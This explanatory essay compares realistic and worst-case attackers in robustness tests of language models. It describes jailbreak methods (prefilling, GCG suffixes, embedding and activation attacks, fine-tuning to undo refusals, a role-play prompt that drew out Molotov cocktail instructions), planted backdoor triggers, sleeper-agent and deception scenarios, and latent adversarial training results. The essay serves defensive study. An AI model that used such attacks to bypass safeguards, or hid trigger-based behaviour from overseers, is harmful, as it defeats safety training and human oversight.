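# Realistic and worst-case attackers in tests of a language model's internal vulnerabilities

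## Attacker access and a model's internal states

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next word is and picking one. Developers train the models they sell to decline certain requests, such as for help building a weapon, and some users look for ways around that training. Most of these attackers can only type text into the model, but someone who has a copy of it can also change its internal states, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A developer who claims that a model withstands attack therefore has to say which attacker it withstands. Security researchers call this description a threat model, and it covers the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. The access level is the set of system parts that the attacker can read or change, and it determines which internal states the attacker can bring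 about.

### One prompt through a transformer

Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a user types "Who killed Roger Ackroyd?" Like almost all current language models, this one is a transformer, which converts text into numbers and passes them through a stack of similar layers.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The service adds other tokens around these, such as the developer's standing instructions and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The embedding layer then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token during training. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses as its example a small model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and vectors of about 768 numbers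 each.

From here on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and each layer reads from it and adds a result back. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "royd" can pick up something from "killed" and "Roger" earlier in the sentence. A small feed-forward network then works on each position by itself. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts one layer's work in a line:

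$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$. These vectors are the model's activations, or internal states. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and in large models each vector can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a score $z_i$ (a logit) for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

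$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice of token is. The service draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. If training has worked, the most likely opening of a reply to the Ackroyd question is some form of apology, and the rest of a refusal follows.

The weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout, so the same tokens give the same activations, apart from small fluctuations in live services. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) attribute these fluctuations to the hardware and to other requests in the same batch. An attacker who can choose only tokens is limited to reachable states, meaning states that some prompt produces. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ different six-token strings,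 far too many to try, but these still produce only separate points in a continuous space, so a given vector is not guaranteed to be reachable.

### Who can touch what

Users of a chat application see only text, as do ordinary customers of an API, the interface through which other programs send requests to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls this the generation-only setting. The attacker writes the user's part of the conversation and can cause any internal state which that text produces together with the tokens the service adds. In practice, the attacker gets little useful feedback, because refusals look much alike and it is hard to tell when an attempt nearly succeeded.

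Some services also return probabilities for the tokens they generate. These reveal no new internal states, but they make the attacker's search for a working prompt easier. If a rewording raises the chance of an answer starting with "The" from 0.1% to 2%, the attacker knows to keep it, even though the visible reply is still an apology. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned the 5 to 20 highest log-probabilities for each token. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) gives 20 as the documented maximum at both OpenAI and Google. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with more access, who gets a score for every token in the vocabulary. Papers classify access to these scores differently. Nasr and colleagues count it as black-box access, in which the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Charnock, Tlaie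 and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify it as "grey-box", together with a view of some activations.

Prefilling lets the attacker write the start of the model's answer. In the notation of *J-Anchor* (2026), the answer begins at position $p$, the attacker fixes its first $k$ tokens, and the model generates the rest from position $p + k$. If the attacker prefills "The murderer is", the model computes its next token from the internal states of an answer that is already under way. This works because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. Those states still come from tokens and unchanged weights, but in ordinary use they would arise only if the model had opened its answer that way itself, which its training makes unlikely.

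Prefilling has innocent uses, such as forcing replies into a data format like JSON, which Anthropic's developer guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Anthropic's API accepted prefilled answers in late 2025, but OpenAI's did not. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for February 5, 2026 list Claude Opus 4.6 as not supporting them. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can prefill its answers with any text.

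A fine-tuning service gives an attacker more influence over a model's internal states than prompting alone. The customer uploads example prompts with the answers they want, the provider adjusts the weights to fit, and the customer then queries the adjusted model without seeing its weights or activations. The six tokens of the Ackroyd question are the same as before, but they pass through altered layers, and the resulting states may be ones that no prompt produced in the original model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, that is, to undo its refusals.

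Fewer people have fine-tuning access than a year ago. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and its remaining active customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The levels of access are also not strictly ordered. In 2025, Anthropic's API let customers prefill responses but not fine-tune, while OpenAI's let them fine-tune but not prefill.

An attacker who has the full weights has white-box access. They can read every activation and compute gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each number in the model to make a chosen output more likely. They can also replace any activation with any other vector, even one that no input could produce. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, has this access, while for a closed model it is limited to the developer's staff and anyone who steals the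 weights.

Developers often give external evaluators only black-box access, according to Charnock and colleagues. An evaluator of a closed model may therefore be unable to run attacks that a hobbyist can run on an open one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes an alternative called "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy the parameters.

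### Four kinds of attack

An input-space attack changes only the model's input. For example, a user might try to make the detective-novel model reveal the ending by claiming to be the book's editor, checking the last chapter for errors.

An embedding-space attack bypasses the tokenizer and replaces the vectors that represent the tokens. In the small model above, the six vectors of the Ackroyd question contain 4,608 numbers, and an attacker can use gradient descent to adjust all of them until "The murderer is" becomes the most likely opening. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) applied this attack to Llama-2-7b-chat with real harmful requests and no limit on how far the vectors could move. The attack triggered the compliant opening every time, several orders of magnitude faster than text attacks of the time, and the resulting vectors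 matched no word.

A latent perturbation changes activations deeper in the model while it runs. The simplest kind is activation steering. The attacker records the activations at a middle layer for questions the model answers and for questions it declines, takes the difference between the two averages, and adds that fixed vector while the model processes the Ackroyd question. A weight attack changes the model's weights, for instance by fine-tuning it on a few dozen questions and answers that spoil the plots of other novels. Che and colleagues call any attack that goes beyond the input "model tampering". Of the eleven attacks they compare, five work through text, two perturb embeddings or later activations, and four alter weights.

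Finding an attack can require more access to a model than carrying it out. GCG, a widely used method that appends a string of odd-looking tokens to a request, needs gradients to find that string. But the string is plain text, so an attacker with only a chat window may be able to use one that someone else found with white-box access. Schwinn and colleagues note that strings found on open models of 7 billion parameters also worked on GPT-4, whose weights the attackers had never seen. Embedding attacks do not transfer this way, because every model has its own embedding space and a commercial API usually accepts only text.

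### Robustness and the set of allowed attacks

Write $A$ for the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and $L(a)$ for the loss under attack $a$, a number for how badly the model behaves. In the running example $L(a)$ is 0 if the model keeps the ending to itself and 1 if it names the murderer. The worst case is then

$$R(A) = \sup_{a \in A} L(a)$$

where sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that no loss in the set exceeds; for most purposes it can be read as "the maximum". A model is robust against $A$ when $R(A)$ is low. Adding attacks to $A$ can raise this number and can never lower it.

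Whether a model is robust depends on $A$. The detective-novel model is perfectly robust if $A$ contains only the plain question, but no model is robust if $A$ contains every possible change to the weights, since the attacker could fine-tune it to recite endings on request. Real models fall between these extremes, and their scores depend heavily on $A$. Che and colleagues took a Llama 3 model that answered 70% of a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology correctly and trained it to remove that knowledge, using a method called representation rerouting. Its score fell to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best of their five text attacks raised the score to 28%, and the best of their six tampering attacks raised it to 66%. Someone whose attackers can only send prompts could reasonably call that model robust, but a developer about to publish its weights could not.

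Smaller differences in $A$ matter too. Schwinn and colleagues examined a defense with a certified guarantee. A second model judged every possible substring of each incoming message, and the defense refused if any looked harmful. Because a harmful instruction is always one of its message's substrings, the defense could do no worse than the second model's judgment of that instruction. This guarantee was sound, but it covered only attacks that keep a harmful instruction in the message. Schwinn and colleagues went outside that set by changing "exploit vulnerabilities" to "do things" and using an optimized string of gibberish to supply the rest. They got the harmful answer with nothing flagged. The attack took them less than a day, though it was a single demonstration and not a full evaluation.

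Access is therefore only part of what determines $A$. A usable threat model also includes whether the attacker may rewrite the whole message or only append to it, how many tokens they may change, whether images count as input, and how much compute they have. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, about 256,000 queries in all, to optimize a 20-token suffix. An API provider could easily notice that many queries, though running them on one's own hardware is routine.

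Nobody can compute the supremum for a large model, so testers try some attacks and record the worst result, which can only be a lower bound on $R(A)$. They usually publish the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack produces the unwanted behavior. These two rates can differ greatly. If each attempt at a request succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, the success rate is 1% per attempt, but an attacker who tries each request a hundred times can expect to succeed on $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of requests.

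The loss can represent two kinds of harm. Misuse is harm caused by a person who gets the model to help, while misalignment is harm that comes from the model's own aims or dispositions, without a user seeking it. In both cases, the tester has to choose $A$ before the results are very informative. $A$ could be the set of attacks that real attackers can carry out, or a larger set that includes changes to the activations that perhaps no prompt could produce. A model that withstands the larger set has some safety margin.

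## The argument for testing against a stronger attacker than any real one

Researchers first argued for giving testers more power than any real attacker because they were worried about misalignment. A model might behave well on every input its developers could try but badly on one they couldn't. Testing with prompts could never rule this out, so the researchers looked for tests that didn't require finding that input. The argument only later became advice about chatbots and hostile users.

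### Failures that no test prompt can trigger

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, starts from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's notion of "acceptable" behavior. Making an honest mistake or doing nothing interesting is acceptable, but deceiving the developers is not. The aim is a model that performs well on average and always behaves acceptably.

Ordinary testing gives only weak support for "always". Suppose a model behaves acceptably with some unknown probability $p$ at each step, independently of the other steps, and that before testing every value of $p$ is equally likely. After $n$ acceptable steps the probability density of $p$ is $(n+1)p^n$, and the chance of at least one unacceptable step among the next $m$ is

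$$1-\int_0^1 (n+1)\,p^{n+m}\,dp=\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

A developer who tests a model on a million prompts without a failure, and then serves a million more, should still put the chance of at least one failure among the new prompts at about one half. To lower that chance to 1%, they could serve only about ten thousand. Even these estimates assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which Hubinger thinks would be very hard to guarantee.

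The usual way to do better is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. Hubinger repeats an example of Christiano's in which this fails. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that a company published as a factoring challenge. In the example, a model behaves perfectly until the two primes appear in its input. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, so a model could easily contain the check, but a tester would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behavior, even if they understood exactly how the model worked. If someone later publishes the factors, users will include them in prompts and trigger it.

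The example still works. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of a smaller number from the same challenge, which were found with the AI model Claude in September 2026. At the end of November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that RSA-2048 itself had been cracked, but *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reports no public evidence for it. A few days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). If someone did factor RSA-2048, the thought experiment would only need a new number, because it works with any condition that is easier to check than to meet.

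Some conditions of this sort are much more ordinary. A model trained on web text up to a certain year could treat a later date as a sign that training is over. A tester can type a later date, but has to think of it first. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with a "sleeper agent", a model that its developers had trained to turn harmful when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training without that cue could even strengthen the behavior. Other conditions might never be met. For example, nobody has proved that there is a text whose SHA-512 fingerprint (a standard 512-bit summary of a file) consists entirely of zeros. If a model's bad behavior depended on seeing such a text, the tester could not even show that the behavior will ever happen.

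### Descriptions in place of prompts

Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input that it cannot produce. He calls such a description a pseudo-input. For example, anyone can write down the pseudo-input "a message containing the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. Hubinger calls training against these descriptions relaxed adversarial training. The word "relaxed" comes from optimization, where relaxing a problem means dropping some of its constraints to make it easier to solve.

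Christiano sets two requirements for pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions of possible inputs. It must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and the adversary must be able to find a bad pseudo-input easily if there is one. The first requirement allows "an input that contains X" but excludes "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on an input that fits that description.

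Drawing this line by hand is awkward, and Hubinger replaces it with a weight. Each description $\alpha$ counts in proportion to how likely it is to come true once the model is in use:

$$P(\text{bad}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\, P(\text{bad}\mid\alpha)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that after publication one message in a million contains the factors, and that the model always misbehaves on those messages. The product of the two probabilities is one in a million, or about a thousand failures in a billion messages, and the adversary reached that figure without factoring anything. Because the product is the probability that the description holds and the model misbehaves, it can't exceed the total probability of misbehavior. It can be far lower if the adversary overlooks the description that matters.

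Someone still has to estimate $P(\text{bad}\mid\alpha)$, and Hubinger gives this job to an overseer, an enhanced version of the model with people in the loop, at least at first. The overseer can't run the model on an example, so it has to look inside the model for anything that responds to the factors. The proposal therefore depends on tools for reading a model's internals that work even on a deceptive model.

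### The Surgeon and the factor of safety

Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposes using the internals more directly. While an "Agent" processes an input, a "Surgeon" sees its activations and searches for a change to them that makes the output as bad as possible. The developer then trains the Agent to behave well despite the change. If the RSA-2048 model has an internal switch between good and bad behavior, the Surgeon can flip it without the primes. Jermyn compares the result to intrusive thoughts, since the Agent has to cope with a harmful idea that arrives during a harmless task.

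In 2024 the idea moved from thought experiments to existing language models. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained models to withstand changes to their activations. They wanted to prevent failures that developers do not foresee, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, and said they were not defending against an attacker who can manipulate activations. They acknowledged that no input could produce some of the internal states used in training, but saw this as an advantage. Searching a larger space might cover some of the failures that a search among prompts misses because nobody thinks to look for them.

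Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, extends the argument from training to testing and connects it with safety engineering. Builders often design a structure to hold several times its maximum expected load, and he mentions a factor of five. By analogy, developers should test a language model under small changes to its activations and weights, even if its users will only send it text. Such a test is a conservative proxy, meaning that it is harsher than real conditions, so passing it supports a claim about them.

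The analogy is weaker than it looks because load on a floor is a single quantity, so a floor that holds five hundred people will hold one hundred. Prompts and changes to activations have no common scale, so nobody can identify a change five times as severe as the worst jailbreak. Builders also have long experience of which safety factors are enough. Casper presents the link between resistance to internal attacks and resistance to unforeseen prompts as a hypothesis to test. In the talk, he announces experiments on it with Zora Che and others, who published them in 2025.

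### The argument in three premises

Without the analogy, the argument needs three premises:

1. **Containment.** For every attack that a real attacker could make, the relaxed set contains one that makes the model behave at least as badly.
2. **Search.** If the relaxed set contains a failure, the testers' search will find it.
3. **Feasibility.** A model can pass the test and still be useful.

If a model passes this test, its developer can therefore call it robust against real attackers, including those with methods nobody has thought of.

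The mathematics of containment is short. Take any real attack $a$. By the premise there is a relaxed attack $b$ with $L(a) \le L(b)$, and $L(b)$ is at most the supremum over all relaxed attacks. Since this holds for every $a$,

$$\sup_{a \in A_{\text{real}}} L(a) \;\le\; \sup_{b \in A_{\text{relaxed}}} L(b)$$

or $R(A_{\text{real}}) \le R(A_{\text{relaxed}})$. If a model withstands everything in the relaxed set, it withstands everything in the real one.

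Testers cannot measure the right-hand side, though. The worst result they record, $\hat{R}$, is only a lower bound on it, so the real risk could be higher or lower than $\hat{R}$. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search over activations breaks a model on 4 of 200 harmful requests, and that a perfect search would have broken it on 60. The tester reports 2%, but prompts might succeed on up to 30%, and the tester could not tell this from the data.

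The search premise closes the gap. If the search always comes within some margin $\eta$ of the true worst case, then

$$R(A_{\text{real}}) \le R(A_{\text{relaxed}}) \le \hat{R} + \eta$$

and a low score with a small $\eta$ really is reassuring. In the invented example $\eta$ was 28 percentage points. Testers can get a rough idea of it by planting failures in a model and counting how many the search recovers, although natural failures may be harder to find than planted ones. A weak search produces false passes, and several published defenses have owed their scores to one.

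There may also be failures that no practical search can find. Jermyn worries about a model whose computations are in effect encrypted, so that its behavior no longer depends on any internal switch that a Surgeon could recognize. Computer scientists have proved that backdoors planted in relatively simple models can be as hard to detect as modern encryption is to break, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so well hidden by accident, but the result means that a tester with full access to a model may still fail to find what is in it.

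Christiano's two requirements for pseudo-inputs correspond to feasibility and search. He did not need to require containment, because every prompt has a description that fits only that prompt, namely "the input is exactly this text". Containment also holds for an attacker who can set every activation to any value, since this attacker could directly produce any activations that a prompt could. It becomes doubtful once the tester limits how far the activations may move. The tester sets that limit for feasibility, so tightening it supports feasibility but makes containment more doubtful.

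### What a pass and a failure show

The detective-novel model can show how this works. All the distances here are invented. Suppose the tester records the model's vector at a middle layer for the question "Who killed Roger Ackroyd?" and tries every other vector within a distance of 8, a ball of radius 8 around the original. For simplicity, suppose also that the rest of the answer depends on this one vector. (In a real transformer the later layers read the vectors at all positions, and a longer prompt has more positions.)

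Two users are trying to get the model to reveal the book's ending. One claims to be the book's editor, and this moves the vector by 5. The other writes a long role-play in which a dying detective dictates his memoirs, and this moves it by 12.

| Result of the test at radius 8 | Editor prompt (moves the vector by 5) | Role-play prompt (moves it by 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that no vector in the ball reveals the ending | Cannot work | Unknown |
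| Search found no vector that reveals the ending | Probably fails, if the search was good | Unknown |
| Search found a revealing vector at distance 7 | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the top left cell is a deduction, and it needs a proof that nobody can give for a large model. In practice, a pass looks like the middle row. It is evidence that the editor prompt would fail, and the evidence is only as strong as the search was good. It gives no evidence about the role-play, which lies outside the ball.

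The failure in the bottom row settles neither case. No text may produce the vector at distance 7, and the model may still refuse at the editor's vector, two units closer. The Llama 3 model in the previous section is a real example, since tampering restored its hazardous biology knowledge but text attacks recovered hardly any of it.

A failure shows that the ending is still in the model and that a push of length 7 brings it out. A developer about to publish the weights should treat that as a working attack. For a model that will only ever be available through an API, the failure is a warning that may be false, and the developer has to decide how many false alarms to accept. Someone who wants the safety margin will accept many. But if every model fails, the test doesn't separate safe models from dangerous ones.

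### How large to make the ball

The tester could enlarge the ball to a radius of 12 to cover the role-play prompt. In the previous section's small model, where each vector has 768 numbers, this multiplies the ball's volume by $1.5^{768}$, or roughly $10^{135}$. Nearly all of the added vectors have nothing to do with the role-play, and the model now has to behave well on every one of them.

Some of those vectors may belong to questions that the model ought to answer. Suppose the developer does not mind spoilers for other novels, that "Who killed Sir Charles Baskerville?" produces a vector 10 away from the Ackroyd one, and that the tester counts any answer opening with "The murderer is" as a failure. The layers above cannot tell whether the vector they receive came from an honest question about Baskerville or from an attack on the Ackroyd question. If they refuse everywhere within a radius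 of 12, they refuse the Baskerville question too. Containment and feasibility can therefore hold together only for a radius $r$ with

$$d_{\text{jailbreak}} \le r < d_{\text{legitimate}}$$

where $d_{\text{jailbreak}}$ is the distance to the farthest jailbreak that works and $d_{\text{legitimate}}$ is the distance to the nearest question the model should answer. With 12 on the left and 10 on the right, no radius will do. The tester could avoid the clash by counting only answers that name Ackroyd's murderer, but attacks on real models often aim at a compliant opening because it is easy to optimize.

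Near the output a large ball breaks any model at all. The score of token $i$ is the product of the final vector with that token's row $u_i$ of the last matrix (leaving aside the rescaling that most models apply first). If the refusal token $j$ leads the harmful token $i$, an attacker can close the gap with a push of length

$$\frac{z_j - z_i}{\lVert u_i - u_j \rVert}$$

If the lead is 12 and the rows are 3 apart (these numbers are also invented), a push of 4 is enough, which is within the tester's ball of radius 8. Jermyn makes the same point with a model that should never output the word "kill", since a Surgeon working on the last layer can always force that output. He would keep the Surgeon away from the last few layers, let it change perhaps 10% of the activations in any other layer, and cap the size of each change. These limits improve feasibility but weaken containment, because rewording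 a prompt can change all of a layer's activations at once.

Limiting the Surgeon to a small ball can make the test miss even the case it was meant to catch. A reader of Jermyn's post pointed out that the RSA-2048 model might have one activation that is tiny until the primes appear and then becomes enormous. A Surgeon limited to small changes couldn't make that activation enormous directly. It would have to change the many activations that feed into it, and finding the right changes might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the total size of the changes instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones. Jermyn welcomed the suggestion and wanted the limit to depend on how large the model's weights allow its activations to grow.

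People have set the radius by trial and error. Casper and colleagues tried a range of sizes and acknowledged that a perturbation's size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. They also kept each altered activation between the lowest and highest values in the current batch of examples, to avoid irrelevant parts of the space. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise ran sweeps and kept the bounds that worked well in training. A radius chosen this way may work well for training, but it is less suitable for a test because nobody knows which jailbreaks lie inside it.

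### Latent adversarial training

Feasibility requires a model that passes, and latent adversarial training (LAT) is an attempt to make one. Write the model as two parts, $f$ for the layers below the point of attack and $g$ for the layers above it. Standard adversarial training perturbs the input $x$. LAT perturbs $f(x)$, the activations that the lower layers pass on, and its objective in the version of Casper and colleagues is

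$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the model's weights, $y_i$ is the answer the developer wants for the prompt $x_i$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model is from giving that answer, and $\epsilon$ is the radius of the ball. Each training round works through the formula from the inside out. The prompt first goes through the lower layers. The adversary then adjusts $\delta_i$ by gradient steps to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed, shrinking $\delta_i$ back to length $\epsilon$ whenever it grows longer. Finally, the developer keeps $\delta_i$ fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss. The next round starts with a new search for $\delta_i$.

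This version is untargeted, since the adversary only pushes the model away from the right answer and any wrong one will do. In the targeted version of Sheshadri and colleagues the adversary has a particular bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$ in mind, such as actual instructions for a harmful request, and looks for

$$\min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

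The developer still trains the model toward the refusal, $y_i$. For targeting, the developer therefore needs some idea of what the bad behavior looks like, but not of what triggers it.

Casper and colleagues perturbed one layer at a time and chose layer 4 of 32 for Llama-2-7b-chat. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by perturbing four layers spread through the network, each with its own perturbation bound, and they attacked only the token positions in the prompt. Both groups also trained on harmless material to keep the model useful.

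The untargeted results were uneven. On image classification, LAT did much better than ordinary adversarial training at resisting 18 kinds of attack it had not trained on and at removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model and a trigger sets off. On text classification, its advantage was about 1%. On text generation, LAT removed backdoors better with one dataset and worse with another, and under some settings both methods strengthened a backdoor. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

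Sheshadri and colleagues did this with targeted LAT. The table gives their attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. The rates for the two trained versions are averages over three training runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and higher scores are better.

| | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
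| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (optimized tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

All six attacks work through tokens, so practice against internal attacks carried over to them. But plain refusal training had already achieved most of the improvement on five of the six. The last column adds two kinds of training at once, so the table doesn't show how much of the remaining improvement is due to LAT. On Llama 2, the group also trained against embedding attacks alone, and adding LAT made the model more robust on average. The combination also matched or beat R2D2, an older method that trains on GCG strings, on all but one measure, with more than 700 times fewer passes through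 the model.

The hardened Llama 3 model still answered a user who claimed to be learning about twentieth-century history at school and asked about the history of Molotov cocktails and how one is made. The group found this prompt by hand, and none of its automated attacks had included anything like it. Training against a strong internal adversary evidently does not make a model safe from every casual user. The prompt may have moved the activations farther than the training bound allowed, or the training may have left failures within the bound.

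The backdoor experiment comes closest to the RSA-2048 case. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted a secret keyword that switched off harmlessness, and tried to remove the effect without using the keyword. They trained each model to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, with and without LAT. A separate model then scored the answers, with higher scores meaning safer. With the keyword "SpyL4bb" in the prompt, the original model scored −6.95. Ordinary preference training raised the score to −1.27, and preference training with LAT raised it to 2.78. For "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" the three scores were −10.1, −4.3 and 2.5. The weakest readable result was for "ILoveAppleJuice", where the LAT model scored about 0 with the keyword and 3.9 without it, so part of the backdoor had probably survived.

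The group tested LAT on only five models with planted keywords, all under 10 billion parameters, which is too little to support its suggestion that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem. The trainers also knew roughly what the bad behavior was, which a developer worried about a deceptive model might not. Jermyn expected LAT to work only if developers apply it before a model has learned to deceive, and nothing in the keyword models worked against removing the planted behavior. Another reader of his post objected that training against a Surgeon rewards a model for hiding its switches as well as for losing them. Jermyn agreed that there is pressure to hide them, but hoped that real robustness would be easier to learn.

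In their last set of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT to strengthen unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Zephyr-7B answered 62.5% of a test on hazardous biology correctly, where guessing gives 25%. Gradient ascent, a standard unlearning method, reduced this to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%. The group then retrained the models repeatedly on two examples from the forbidden material, for up to 20 steps. The model trained without LAT returned to 63.0%, about its original score, while the LAT model rose to 55.4%. Across all the methods and subjects they tried, this retraining restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it.

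## The argument for testing against the access and budget attackers have

Sheshadri and colleagues hardened a Llama 3 model with embedding attacks and LAT, and it lost a little general knowledge in the process. Part of what it gained was resistance to direct changes to its activations, which nobody can make through a chat window. For a developer whose users only send text, that resistance helps only if it carries over to prompts.

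Critics of worst-case testing argue that a system is secure only relative to a threat model, so a test should use the threat model that applies to that system. Attackers choose the easiest method that works, which rarely involves gradients, let alone editing activations. A model's failure against an attack nobody can make is weak evidence of how it would handle the attacks people can make. Defending against such an attack also makes the model less useful and takes up researchers' time. If these claims are right, testers should give their simulated attackers the access and budget of real ones.

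A tester limited to real attackers' access and budget can estimate $R(A_{\text{real}})$ directly, without a containment premise. The tester still has to search well and know what belongs in $A_{\text{real}}$, and that set must not grow while the model is in use.

### Stop signs and small perturbations

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made the general argument about image classifiers. In most papers on defending these models, the rules were that the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly, within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original. This is the ball from the previous section, with pixels in place of activations. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether attackers would follow these rules against the real systems that the papers gave as motivation.

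The most common example was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Designing the alterations takes effort and expertise, and they may not work on the car's actual system. Someone who wants to cause a crash can instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which reliably keeps the car from reading it. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to handle missing ones anyway.

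Other attackers have even less reason to be subtle. A pirate streaming a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film it off a television. A spammer can write anything that still delivers the advertisement, and a thief can show a stolen phone's face-recognition camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. Chatbot users who write jailbreaks have similar freedom, since nobody checks that a jailbreak stays close to an innocent question.

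Robustness inside the ball did not protect against these freer attackers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best defense of the time had withstood every attempt to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change background pixels by any amount, which left the digits legible. An attacker with no knowledge of the model could also defeat it by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six queries. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped introduce the small-perturbation rules as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would extend to other problems, but they did not seem to. This history should worry anyone who uses a ball of activations as a conservative proxy, although the MNIST defense failed on images outside the ball, where passing the test guarantees nothing.

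The defenses also had a cost, because many of them made more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Suppose a defense lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs by $c$ and raises its accuracy under one kind of attack by $g$, and that a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks of that kind. The defense pays off when $pg \ge (1-p)c$, which is the same as

$$p \ge \frac{c}{c+g}$$

In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, one defense was worth having only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice. If no user can carry out the attack, $p$ is zero and the defense is not worth any downside, unless it also helps against something users can do.

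This calculation counts all errors equally, but one answer that helps build a weapon may do far more harm than one needless refusal. If it does $w$ times as much, the threshold falls to $c/(c+wg)$. A defense with a loss $c$ of 2 percentage points and a gain $g$ of 30 becomes worthwhile at 6.3% attackers when $w$ is 1, and at about 0.007% when $w$ is 1,000. A developer worried about catastrophic misuse can therefore use this formula to justify defending against very rare attackers, but not against impossible ones.

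### What attackers have been seen to do

At a July 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. A security company then gave them data from its deep learning phishing detector, which had been unsure about some 9,000 web pages in one month. The vast majority of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. The group examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

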